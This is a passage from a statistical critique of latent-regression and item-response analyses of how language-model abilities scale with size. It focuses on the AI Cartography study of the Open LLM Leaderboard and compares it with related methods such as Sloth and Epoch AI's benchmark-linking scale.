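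Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, analyse the same problem for wording. A benchmark usually has one version of each question, and the same people or process produced them all, so the effects of their style may not average out. Jo and Wilson add a wording term to the response model and assume that it averages zero over the natural phrasings of a question. Without that assumption, the data cannot separate the effects of wording from ability or item properties. Testing several paraphrases makes the assumption more plausible, though the choice of paraphrases is a further assumption.

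Comparing capabilities still requires anchors. If knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities measured by separate benchmarks, each benchmark may have its own common shift. A steeper reasoning slope could mean that reasoning grows faster or that the reasoning benchmark has a more awkward format.

### A straight line on a scale that the analyst chose

A single slope implies that going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds as much ability as going from 10 to 100 billion. Suppose ability actually follows 1.5x − 0.25x², where x is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions. Ability then rises by 1.25 over the first step and 0.75 over the second, so a study of small language models would report a much steeper slope than a study of large ones. Adding a squared term to the regression, or giving each size range its own average, will show the bend if the data cover enough sizes. The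 curves for some hard items may even turn downwards, which a single line for ability cannot represent.

Guessing can produce a bend when ability really does follow a straight line. On a question with four options, a language model that knows nothing still succeeds 25% of the time. The response model can include this floor:

P = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(θ − b)

For an item with b = 0, the chance of success is 29% at an ability of −3, 34% at −2, 45% at −1 and 63% at 0. An analyst who ignored guessing and took the logits of those chances would find gains of 0.25, 0.47 and 0.70, so scaling would seem to be accelerating.

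There is a deeper difficulty, which no amount of data removes. The Rasch model is the same if we replace θ with u = e^θ and the difficulty with v = e^b:

P = u / (u + v)

On the new scale, each tenfold increase in size multiplies ability by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. The predictions are identical, so "linear" and "exponential" growth can describe the same answers. Lewis argues more generally that a capability index's link function, here σ, determines the size of its intervals, and that other link functions can fit benchmark data just as well. If each benchmark could have a link function of its own shape, the data would determine capability only up to a monotonic transformation, so we could tell which language model was more capable but not by how much.

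Lewis also gives a reason not to overstate this. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a logistic scale built from many benchmarks, correlate at about 0.97 with the language models' ranks on the same index, so the broad picture hardly depends on the intervals between scores. A slope depends on those intervals more than a ranking does. Its sign should stay the same under any reasonable change of scale, but such a change could affect whether growth appears to be slowing down, or whether one capability appears to grow 1.3 times as fast as another. It is safest to state slopes in logits or the equivalent odds. For example, an analyst can check the claim that "a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of success on these items by 2.7" against the models' answers at each size.

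The remainders around the line must also be roughly normally distributed. A public leaderboard may include faulty uploads whose ability is far below that of other language models of their size. In the earlier example of 100 language models, one 70-billion-parameter entry 5 logits below the line would lower the slope by about 0.07, nearly as much as the standard error of 0.075 that the slope would have if abilities were known exactly. Plotting the remainders will usually reveal such entries. Modeling the remainders with a heavier-tailed distribution than the normal reduces their influence, as does removing entries that are demonstrably broken.

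### Near-copies of the same language model

Entries that share a base model make slopes look too precise. Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication and point out that it also biases the estimated structure of abilities towards the dominant model families.

Contributor or family effects solve only part of the problem, because they shift a language model's overall ability, while near-copies also tend to miss the same individual items. Two unrelated language models with a 50% chance on each of 1,000 items should agree (both right or both wrong) on about 500 of them. Two versions of one base model with the same overall ability might agree on 900. If the leaderboard includes 200 such versions, a gap in one base model's knowledge can make an item look hard for language models in general. The analyst can detect these shared errors by correlating the residuals of two language models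 across items, which is the check for local independence applied to pairs of models instead of pairs of items.

Clustering may even create the general factor. In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher studied data on people in groups, such as students in schools. In their simulations, groups differed on a single factor, while people within a group differed on several. Analyses that ignored the groups tended to support a bifactor model, although neither level had a bifactor structure. They also typically inflated the general factor's loadings (the weights that link items to the factor).

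The counterpart for language models would be a leaderboard where some families are better at everything because of better training data, while knowledge and reasoning vary separately within each family. Differences in size can also make separate abilities look like one general factor. If two abilities each have a slope of 1 on size x and uncorrelated residuals with variance 0.36, they correlate at 0.64 when Var(x) is 0.64. Size then accounts for the entire apparent general factor, and the correlation disappears among models of equal size. Including contributor effects and size in the regression helps separate these explanations, but the usual equation uses the same discriminations within and between families. With enough families, an analyst can fit a separate factor structure at each level.

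Two simpler checks apply to almost any study. One is to refit the regression with a single entry for each base model and size. The other is to resample whole families instead of individual entries and see how much the slope varies. If the slope falls from 1.0 to 0.6 whenever one family is missing, most of the evidence concerns that family.

### Causes of ability that go with size

Larger language models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways as well. Suppose ability also depends on another cause z, with an effect λ, and the regression leaves z out. The expected slope is

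β + λ × Cov(x, z) / Var(x)

Omitting a cause of performance biases the slope if that cause varies with model size; otherwise it only widens the scatter. If developers use ten times as much training data whenever they make a language model ten times larger, and a tenfold increase in data adds 0.5 logits by itself, a true size effect of 1.0 appears as 1.5. The higher figure fairly summarizes what larger language models have achieved so far, but it overstates the gain a developer would get from enlarging a model without adding data.

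Training methods are another such cause. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not just more computation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

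Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that, with such progress, developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. Some of the progress comes after pretraining, the main stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding successful answers. Pretraining loss could not show that gain because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

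Release date is a rough stand-in for all of this, and leaving it out of the regression can distort comparisons between capabilities. In an invented dataset, knowledge and reasoning both have a true slope of 1. At a fixed size, better methods add 0.4 logits a year to knowledge and 2 to reasoning. Release dates have a standard deviation of half a year and correlate at 0.3 with log size, whose standard deviation is 0.8. Each tenfold increase in size then goes with a release date 0.19 years later, and the estimated slopes are 1.08 for knowledge and 1.38 for reasoning. If newer models tended to be smaller, with a correlation of −0.3, the slopes would be 0.93 and 0.63. The same progress in methods could therefore make reasoning appear to scale better or worse than knowledge, depending on whether newer models were larger or smaller.

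Adding release date, amount of data and training method to the regression helps when the analyst knows them, but it helps less when they are strongly correlated with size. A correlation of 0.9 between log size and log data would make the standard error of the size slope about 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation. Comparing language models within one family removes the differences that the whole family shares. Controlled training runs are better, because researchers change size and hold the recipe constant, but few can afford them at large sizes. Hardy and colleagues caution that on public leaderboards size is correlated with training recipe, data and computing budget, that the labels are of unknown quality, and that no one should read the estimates as causal.

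Size and method can also interact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations whose benefit grows with training computation. In his made-up example, using a mixture-of-experts design is equivalent to having 1.1 times as much computation in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as much in one of 10²⁵. Computation grows by five factors of ten between those runs, and the design adds the equivalent of another log₁₀(4 / 1.1) = 0.56, so ability would rise about 11% faster per tenfold increase in computation than under the older design. A regression that includes the method as a predictor captures this only if it also lets the slope vary with the method.

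### Which number counts as size?

Size is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts language models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Size can mean either the total parameters the model stores or the active parameters it uses for one token.

Suppose two conventional language models with 1 and 10 billion parameters have abilities of −1 and 0, and a mixture of experts with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters has an ability of 0.6. A line fitted to all three has a slope of 0.8 per tenfold increase in total parameters, or 1.3 per tenfold increase in active parameters. Total parameters limit how much a language model can store, and active parameters limit how much computation it does per token, so neither count is right for every purpose. The analyst can include both as predictors, or fit conventional language models separately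 and report how much the slope changes.

For many leading systems, neither number is public. McCandlish noted that laboratories usually keep training computation secret for competitive reasons, and many withhold parameter counts too. Restricting the analysis to language models of known size therefore excludes many of the leading ones. Using outside estimates adds error to the predictor, which, unlike error in ability, biases the slope towards zero. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.3 on the log scale, and a slope of 1 shrinks to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. The errors may also be systematic. According to McCandlish, outsiders have generally overestimated Claude's training computation. Overestimating every language model by the same factor would change only the intercept, but overestimating the largest ones most would flatten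 the slope.

### Is a latent trait the right theory of capability?

Even if all these checks succeed, a critic could still reject the idea of a latent ability. Jo and Wilson argue that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of capability, and that item response theory is only one candidate. Classical test theory defines capability as average performance on a set of items. Cognitive diagnostic models replace ability with a list of skills that a test-taker has or lacks, and an item may require several at once. Bayesian network models also allow one skill to depend on another. All of these approaches come from the study of people and, in their standard forms, treat departures from the theory as random error. Language models instead make systematic errors, for instance when a change in wording or context shifts their performance.

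Jo and Wilson tested seven open language models on eight tasks under four of these theories. Classical test theory and item response theory gave mostly the same rankings, but one language model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. The two skill-based theories gave different scores for social reasoning. The cognitive diagnostic model had to count failures on a film recommendation task against that skill. The network also included world knowledge as a skill and attributed some of the failures to it, so its social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

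This kind of disagreement can change the conclusion about scaling. Suppose a language model needs one skill to solve a simple item and three unrelated skills to solve a complex one, and a tenfold increase in size raises its chance of having any given skill from 50% to 80%. Its chance of solving a simple item rises by the same amount, a gain of 1.4 logits. Its chance of solving a complex item rises from 13% (0.5³) to 51% (0.8³), a gain of 2.0 logits. A latent regression with a separate ability for each kind of item would estimate that complex reasoning scales over 40% faster, even though, under the skill theory, every skill grew at the same rate and complex items only needed more of them.

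A defender of item response models can answer that average accuracy also depends on a theory, usually an unstated one, and that the assumptions of a latent regression are at least explicit enough to test. Jo and Wilson would accept much of this. They hold that no theory is strictly better than the others, and they ask evaluators to say what a higher score means and to check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories. They also discuss the view that benchmarks should mainly predict results in actual use. They agree that interpretable scores cannot replace such predictions, but think an explicit theory helps clarify what is being predicted.

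The reply works if θ is only a summary. An analyst can then judge a latent regression by how well it predicts the answers that language models of new sizes give to new items, without deciding whether reasoning is a single quantity. The reply is less effective at defending claims that a capability itself has grown. In the skill example, a latent regression would predict performance on similar complex items quite well, but it could mislead a developer about items that need six skills.

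## What did mixed latent regression find on the Open LLM Leaderboard?

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues applied the bifactor regression to thousands of language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, in what they believe is the first study to use these methods on AI benchmarks. General ability rose steeply with model size. The ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and problem-solving, also rose, but less steeply and much less consistently. The other five specific abilities hardly changed. Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge gains more from size than complex reasoning does. The general slope describes this leaderboard fairly well, but the contrast between knowledge and reasoning is much weaker than it looks.

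### The language models and the items

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for language models with openly available weights and tested every submission with the same software. The data cover 4,287 submissions up to 13 March 2025 and nearly 88 million answers. Six submissions had no valid parameter count, so the regression uses the other 4,281.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Average score |
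|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and problem-solving in many subjects | 11,864 | 34% |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks chosen for their difficulty | 5,758 | 49% |
| GPQA | graduate-level questions written by experts | 1,192 | 30% |
| MuSR | reasoning that combines several pieces of information | 712 | 43% |
| MATH Level 5 | difficult high-school mathematics | 686 | 12% |
| IFEval | following instructions that a program can check | 531 | 42% |

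The six benchmarks have 20,743 items, too many to fit at once, so Hardy and colleagues used small random samples of items from each benchmark. They drew 400 samples to compare factor structures and 500 for the regression.

### Which structure fits the answers?

The six candidate structures differ in how they connect the benchmarks. In the simplest, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In the second, a single general ability explains performance on all the benchmarks. The third is hierarchical, with a general ability that affects items only through the benchmark abilities. The fourth lets the benchmark abilities correlate. The last two are the bifactor model and a version of it in which the specific factors may correlate.

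The table gives two measures of how well they did. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a structure reproduces the correlations between items than a baseline that assumes the items are uncorrelated. A perfect fit scores 1. The AUC, computed on answers held out of the fit, is the chance that the response model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5.

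| Structure | CFI | CFI with shuffled labels | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| One general ability | 0.76 | – | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The clearest result is that the benchmarks are related. A model that assumes they are unrelated, an assumption implicit in a table of separate scores, reproduces the correlations very badly. However, it predicts individual answers almost as well as the bifactor model, so prediction alone gives little reason to prefer the bifactor model.

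The bifactor model also falls short of a conventional standard for good fit, a CFI of at least 0.95. Hardy and colleagues argue that such thresholds come from studies with a few hundred test-takers and fewer than 30 items, and that in a sample of thousands even trivial errors can look like misfit. The model's RMSEA, another common index of fit, was 0.05, within the conventional limit of 0.06.

The version with correlated specific factors fitted significantly better in every item sample, but Hardy and colleagues set it aside, partly because it predicted held-out answers so poorly. Its low AUC seems more likely to come from a fault in how the scores for the correlated structures were calculated than from overfitting. AUC also falls from 0.89 for the hierarchical structure to 0.55 for the one with correlated abilities, although the two have the same CFI and the same median absolute prediction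 error (0.25). They differ by only nine parameters, which could hardly cause that much overfitting with thousands of language models in the data. If the scores were miscalculated, the case for uncorrelated specific factors is weaker than it appears.

When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the items between benchmarks, the bifactor model's CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the 0.76 of the model with a single general ability. Random groups of items still gave the bifactor model nearly half its advantage, so that part came from its flexibility. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly explain what items share beyond general ability.

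Other dependence between items remained. All six structures underestimated the association between items in different benchmarks, except for MuSR and IFEval items, whose association they overestimated. Shared formats or overlapping skills could produce such errors, but the checks only locate the dependence and don't identify its cause.

The specific factors are also hard to measure. On held-out data, the median reliability of the bifactor scores was 0.85 for general ability, 0.68 for IFEval and 0.62 for MATH. For MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR it was between 0.25 and 0.29. The claims about knowledge and reasoning depend on these last four benchmarks.

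### Where differences in scores come from

A separate analysis used the leaderboard's benchmark scores instead of individual answers. It split the variance in those scores among four sources: the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture (the base family and its generation) and the deployment type, which covers tuning, merging and numerical precision. It included random effects for each source and for their combinations.

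Benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance, mostly because some are harder than others. Contributors accounted for 9%, architecture for 4%, deployment type for 2%, and combinations of these sources for 27%. The remaining 15% was unexplained. Hardy and colleagues emphasise that contributors matter more than architecture, and the order stayed the same when they used finer or coarser categories. But the 95% intervals from their Bayesian fit, 3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architecture, mostly overlap. The contributor category also combines the submitting account with whether the language model or its base has since disappeared from the site, and its share includes the effects of any unrecorded differences in data and training.

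The next model included log size and let its slope vary with every source. The published variances imply an average gain of about 11 points on the leaderboard's scale for each tenfold increase in size. The slopes had a standard deviation of about 10 points across contexts, so if they were normally distributed, about one context in seven would have a negative slope. Benchmarks were the largest single source of this variation (30%), followed by contributors (17%) and architecture (13%).

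Differences between contributors also grow with model size. The standard deviation between contributors was 2.3 points at 1 billion parameters, and the estimates imply 8.1 points at 70 billion. The corresponding figures for architecture are 2.2 and 7.2, so the two sources of variation look much more similar here than in the headline shares.

To summarise how consistent the slope is, Hardy and colleagues define a reliability index:

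R = β² / (β² + τ²)

The index compares the average slope, β, with the variance of the slopes around it, τ². For the raw scores it is 0.53, meaning that variation between contexts is almost as large as the average effect. The paper concludes that a single scaling law for leaderboard scores would be misleading.

### The seven slopes

The latent regression uses the individual answers to relate each of the seven abilities to log model size, tuning labels and contributor. Hardy and colleagues averaged its slopes over the 500 item samples.

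An invented item shows what the slopes mean. A typical 7-billion-parameter language model has a 30% chance of answering it correctly. The item's discrimination is 1 on the general factor and 0.8 on the specific factor of whichever benchmark contains it. The last two columns show the effect of increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters with the same type of tuning.

| Ability | Slope per tenfold increase in size | Reliability index | Gain on the item, in logits | Chance at 70 billion |
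|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (item with no specific factor) | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 55% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1.47 | 65% |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 58% |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 56% |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 56% |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 54% |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 53% |

The general factor accounts for most of the improvement in every benchmark. The specific slope adds 10 percentage points for an MMLU-Pro item and at most 3 for an item from any other benchmark. These figures would change with different discriminations, since an item that depended heavily on the MMLU-Pro factor would gain more from that factor's slope.

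The slopes are in standard deviations of the remainder ε, the part of ability that the predictors do not explain, rather than in logits. Hardy and colleagues used mixedmirt, a function in the R package mirt. In *Mixed effects modeling for MIRT models*, the function's documentation, Chalmers (2024) notes that a latent regression with estimated discriminations can keep the variance of ability fixed. The fixed variance is that of ε. A slope of 1.05 therefore means that a tenfold increase in size goes with a rise in ability of about one standard deviation of ε. If we ignore contributor effects, in about 23% of pairs of language models with the same tuning and a tenfold difference in size, the smaller model would have the higher general ability.

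Each factor has its own unit, so the slopes 0.52 and 1.05 can't be compared directly. *AI Cartography* does not list the item discriminations needed to convert either slope into a gain on real items.

Hardy and colleagues also plotted general ability against model size, using scores from a bifactor model without predictors and scores from the full regression. The relationship was weaker for the bifactor scores, which they attribute to noise from contributors and tuning that the bifactor model doesn't control for. Shrinkage would produce the same difference, because only the regression scores shrink towards the value that size predicts. We therefore can't tell from the plot how much the added controls helped.

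### What does the reliability index measure?

The index depends partly on the size of the slope, so values of 0.05 for the BBH slope and 0.97 for the general slope don't by themselves show how well each was measured. Because β² is in the numerator, the index approaches zero whenever the slope does. A slope of exactly zero would have an index of 0 even if every item sample and every contributor agreed on it.

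We can undo this by solving the formula for τ, the standard deviation of the slopes:

τ = |β| × √((1 − R) / R)

The spread τ is about 0.18 for general ability, 0.10 for IFEval, 0.14 for GPQA and 0.15 for MuSR, so the last three slopes vary less than the general slope despite their low reliability. These values are approximate because they come from rounded figures, and the units differ between abilities. The IFEval slope varies the least of the seven and is consistently close to zero. MMLU-Pro has the largest spread, about 0.45 around an average slope of 0.52. If its slopes were normally distributed, about one in eight would be negative.

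Hardy and colleagues are less clear about what the slopes vary across. They define τ² as the variance of slopes across contributors, which they would estimate by giving each contributor its own slope, but elsewhere they calculate it from the variation between item samples, after subtracting estimation error. These are very different kinds of stability. If half the contributors had a general slope of 1.5 and the other half 0.6, every item sample would give a slope of about 1.05, because each contains answers from the same language models. The index would then be close to 1 if calculated across item samples, and about 0.84 across contributors.

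The published values probably describe item samples, because the main text refers to variance "across bootstraps", its term for the repeated item samples, and the printed code doesn't give contributors separate slopes. If so, 0.97 shows that the general slope hardly depends on which items are drawn. It doesn't show that size has the same effect for different contributors.

It also makes the contrast with 0.53 less impressive. Differences between benchmarks count as instability in the raw-score index, whereas the bifactor regression assigns them to separate slopes. Benchmark terms account for 53% of the slope variance in the raw scores, and removing them would raise the index from 0.53 to about 0.70 without using latent abilities. Most of the remaining variation is between contributors, architectures and deployment types, which an index calculated across item samples leaves out. Hardy and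 colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two indices are not directly exchangeable.

Their table gives no standard errors for the slopes either, so a reader can't tell whether the BBH slope of −0.05 is distinguishable from zero, or whether the data rule out a slope of, say, 0.2.

### Does knowledge grow while reasoning stands still?

Hardy and colleagues report that gains on knowledge-intensive benchmarks depend heavily on model size, even beyond the growth in general ability. They report "diminishing returns" from increasing size on GPQA and BBH, which they class as complex reasoning.

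Reasoning can still improve with model size when its specific slope is slightly negative, because that slope measures only growth beyond general ability. On the invented BBH item, a tenfold increase in size raises the chance of success from 30% to 54%. If reasoning is a large part of what all six benchmarks share, its growth will appear in the general factor, whose slope of 1.05 may largely reflect reasoning. The regression also can't show diminishing returns, because it fits a straight line rather than a curve that could flatten at larger sizes.

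The division of benchmarks into knowledge and reasoning is also questionable. Hardy and colleagues describe GPQA as probing "deep, specialized knowledge" and MMLU-Pro as measuring problem-solving as well as general knowledge. If GPQA counted as a knowledge test, the two knowledge benchmarks would have different specific slopes, one steep and one flat.

GPQA may have been too hard for most of these models. Its questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the average score was 30%. The bifactor equation has no floor for guessing. When most models score close to that floor, their answers contain little information about any ability specific to the benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a flat slope means that the ability is not growing or that the test cannot yet detect the growth.

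BBH has the opposite problem, because its 23 varied tasks may have little in common beyond general ability. Hardy and colleagues make this point and conclude that improvements on BBH come from the general factor. That conclusion about the benchmark is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that the separate skills BBH covers are insensitive to size.

Hardy and colleagues report conflicting results for MuSR. Their text describes a small but significant negative relationship between model size and the MuSR factor in the fully controlled regression, but their table of slopes gives +0.04 with a reliability of 0.07. The text may be describing a line in one of the figures, which they fitted to rescaled scores by a different method. Either way, the direct estimate from the latent regression is close to zero and does not support the claim that larger language models lose some of their capacity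 for soft reasoning.

The MMLU-Pro result is the best evidence that a specific ability grows with model size. The slope is large, and it fits the simple idea that a language model with more parameters can store more facts. However, this slope also varies the most, and the MMLU-Pro factor is one of the least reliably measured.

### The effects of tuning

Some of the largest coefficients belong to tuning, not size. The table shows four of the seven abilities, with the reliability index in brackets.

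| Label | General | IFEval | MuSR | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | −0.22 (0.86) | 1.82 (0.99) | −1.03 (0.47) | 0.29 (0.86) |
| Chat model | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | 0.52 (0.36) | −0.92 (0.79) |
| Tuned for a domain | −1.16 (0.98) | −0.80 (0.95) | 0.39 (0.45) | −0.43 (0.86) |
| Merged from other models | −0.65 (0.89) | −0.79 (0.95) | 0.41 (0.31) | −0.58 (0.80) |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | 0.70 (0.80) | −0.61 (0.87) |
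| Continued pretraining | −1.51 (0.99) | −1.05 (0.86) | 0.72 (0.77) | −0.74 (0.79) |
| Mixture of experts | −0.84 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.00) | −0.08 (0.27) | 0.00 (0.00) |

A chat template puts each question into the conversational format that a chat model expects. Assuming the same discriminations as before, using a template would raise a language model's chance of answering an IFEval item correctly from 50% to 77%, about the same gain as from an 18-fold increase in size. It would lower the chance from 50% to 26% on a MuSR item and from 50% to 32% on a GPQA item. The specific coefficient for GPQA is −0.66 (0.44).

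Hardy and colleagues suggest that this may be an "alignment tax", in which teaching language models to follow instructions weakens their flexible reasoning. The test format could also explain it. On IFEval and MATH, the two benchmarks with clearly positive coefficients, the language model writes out its answer. On GPQA and MuSR it chooses among given options, and a chat template could interfere with that choice without affecting the model's reasoning. Testing the same language models with and without the template would distinguish between the two explanations.

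The mixture-of-experts row is a separate yes-or-no label, but every other model-type coefficient compares one type with a reference type that the table does not identify. Only the differences between these other coefficients are easy to interpret. For instance, chat models exceed pretrained-only models by 0.14 in general ability and by just 0.02 on the IFEval factor.

The 0.02 probably understates how much chat training helps with instructions. Many chat models also use a template, so the template coefficient probably includes most of the benefit. When two labels overlap this much, a regression can estimate their combined effect better than their separate effects.

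The positive MuSR coefficients offset only part of these types' deficit in general ability, so they don't mean that the types do better on MuSR than the reference type. For pretrained models, an item with the discriminations used above changes by −1.19 + 0.8 × 0.70 = −0.63 logits. In every row of the table, the IFEval and MuSR coefficients have opposite signs. This may partly be a correction for the general factor, which ties the two benchmarks together too closely, as the checks on item pairs showed. Such a correction can't explain the fall on MuSR with a chat template, because the general coefficient is negative there too.

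### Why the rankings change

Hardy and colleagues ranked the language models by general ability and compared the result with the leaderboard. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Kendall's τ was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs were in the same order in both. The rankings differed most at the top. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% for general ability, though about 90% stayed within the top tenth. Of the models in the leaderboard's bottom 1%, 64% stayed in the bottom 1%.

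They attribute the changes at the top of the ranking to noise. Some of the changes surely are noise, because small errors can reorder language models with nearly equal scores. But the two rankings also measure different things. The leaderboard averages six benchmarks, so excellent instruction-following raises a language model's position, while a ranking by general ability leaves out whatever is specific to IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark. That part of the score is useful to someone who needs an AI system that follows instructions.

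The new ranking also uses estimates that shrink towards the value predicted from size and tuning, which puts small language models at a disadvantage. If the reliability of general ability is 0.85, two models of the same type, one ten times larger than the other, would get estimates at least 0.16 apart even if they gave identical answers. Averaging over 500 item samples does not remove this difference, because the same shrinkage occurs in every sample.

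### What does the printed code fit?

*AI Cartography* includes the R code for its regression, and the code differs from the equations in two places. One is the mistake noted earlier, where the code assigns the general factor only to the first benchmark's items. Run as printed, it would estimate a "general" slope that describes only that benchmark. This may be an error only in the printed version, since the separate listing for comparing structures assigns the general factor to every item.

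The other difference concerns contributors. The equation gives each contributor a separate effect on each of the seven abilities. The mixedmirt function offers two places to put such an effect. According to *Mixed effects modeling for MIRT models*, the argument `random` adds effects to the intercepts of the responses, while `lr.random` adds them to the latent abilities. The printed code uses `random`, so the response model becomes

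logit(P) = aᵢ₀θₚ₀ + aᵢₖθₚₖ − dᵢ + cₛ

The effect cₛ shifts a contributor's chances by the same number of logits on every item in every benchmark. This captures differences in general ability reasonably well, but it cannot represent a contributor whose language models are unusually good at mathematics and ordinary at everything else. If there are such contributors, the slopes on the specific factors would look more precise than they are.

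The code correctly enters size and tuning through `lr.fixed`, which by default gives every ability its own coefficients, as the equation requires.

The code also sets no lower bound on the discriminations, although the notation in *AI Cartography* lists them as positive. The direction of a weak specific factor could therefore reverse from one item sample to another. Such reversals would pull the average slope towards zero and lower the reliability index. BBH, GPQA and MuSR have weak factors, near-zero slopes and low indices, so the 500 fits are worth checking for reversals. However, the printed code may not be the script that produced the results. The general slope is also the least likely to be affected by the problems with contributors and signs.

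### Size and everything that comes with it

The regression does not include release date, amount of training data or training compute as predictors. A contributor effect does little to make up for their absence, because most people who submit to a leaderboard did not train the base model. For example, one account may submit fine-tuned versions of an old 70-billion-parameter language model and a new 7-billion-parameter one. The newer base model probably benefited from better data and methods. The regression cannot separate the effect of these improvements from the effect of size, so the general slope could be too low or too high.

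The regression also omits the base family, although the analysis of raw scores found that slopes differ between architectures. Hardy and colleagues say that a random effect for architecture could be added in the same way as the one for contributors. This would matter especially for the evidence on large sizes, because when dozens of accounts submit versions of the same 70-billion-parameter base model, the contributor effect treats them as unrelated.

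Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the results causally or treating the factors as definitive components of intelligence. They also say that the submissions do not represent language models in general. The results describe one snapshot of six benchmarks, and a different set of items could change both the strength of the general factor and its meaning.

The snapshot is more than a year and a half old and never included closed commercial systems. Its models averaged 12% on MATH Level 5 and are, as a group, much weaker than today's leading language models, so the slopes are of little use for predicting how further growth in size would affect those leading models.

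## Do other latent models of scaling agree?

Four other methods estimate unobserved abilities that rise with a language model's scale, and they agree only in part. Those that compare skills find that skills grow at different rates, but they disagree about which skills depend most on size. The two methods that contradict each other most sharply share some authors and data.

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) proposes scaling laws for a few latent skills instead of for each benchmark. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes that approach's family effect random and proves results about the estimates. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adds model size to a factor analysis and calls the result the structured capabilities model. Of the four methods, only the item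 response scaling laws of Truong and colleagues use answers to individual items.

| Method | Data | Where scale enters | Families | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth | benchmark averages | size and training tokens predict each skill | a fixed intercept for each | scores of a family's larger members |
| Random-family framework | benchmark averages | size and training tokens predict each skill | a random intercept for each | the same, with 95% intervals |
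| Structured capabilities | averages on 19 subtasks | size predicts each capability | ignored | scores on an unseen subtask |
| Item response scaling laws | single items | computation predicts ability, in a second step | a separate line for each data mixture | which data mixture will do better at a larger size |

### Two ways of compressing benchmark scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced observational scaling laws in 2024. They collected the scores of 77 existing language models on 7 benchmarks instead of training new models at many sizes. They then compressed the scores into principal components, as NAEP and PISA do with questionnaire responses. According to Kearns, three components captured 96.7% of the variance, and the largest captured about 80%. Ruan and colleagues treated the three components as capabilities, let each model family convert training computation into capability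 at its own rate, and used the capabilities to predict performance on other tasks.

Sloth addresses two problems with this method. A family's own rate is hard to estimate when the family has only three to five members. The method also requires the target language model's scores on some benchmarks, so it doesn't help a developer who has yet to train that model.

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compressed the scores further in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each language model a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

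score = σ(a(C − D))

This is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of an item. It can compare language models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose both slopes are 1. An old language model scores 88% on an easy benchmark, and a new one scores 50% on a hard benchmark. A third language model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Its two scores are 4 logits apart, so the hard benchmark is 4 logits harder, and the new language model is 2 logits more capable than the old one.

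Fitting this scale doesn't involve model size. Analysts can relate capability to computation afterwards, but they can't tell from a single capability whether knowledge and reasoning grow at different rates.

### Sloth: common slopes, different starting points

For each skill, Sloth assumes

θ = α_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

where s is size and t is the number of training tokens. The intercept α_f belongs to the family, and all families share the slopes. Economists use equations of this form to describe how efficiently firms turn inputs into output. If two families train language models of the same size on the same amount of data, the more efficient family is ahead by the same amount at every scale. One small member is therefore enough to locate a family's intercept and forecast its larger members.

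The skills then determine each benchmark score:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, the weights λ indicate how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. With 12 benchmarks, 3 skills and 53 families, Sloth estimates 228 numbers, while a method with a separate intercept for every combination of family and benchmark needs 672.

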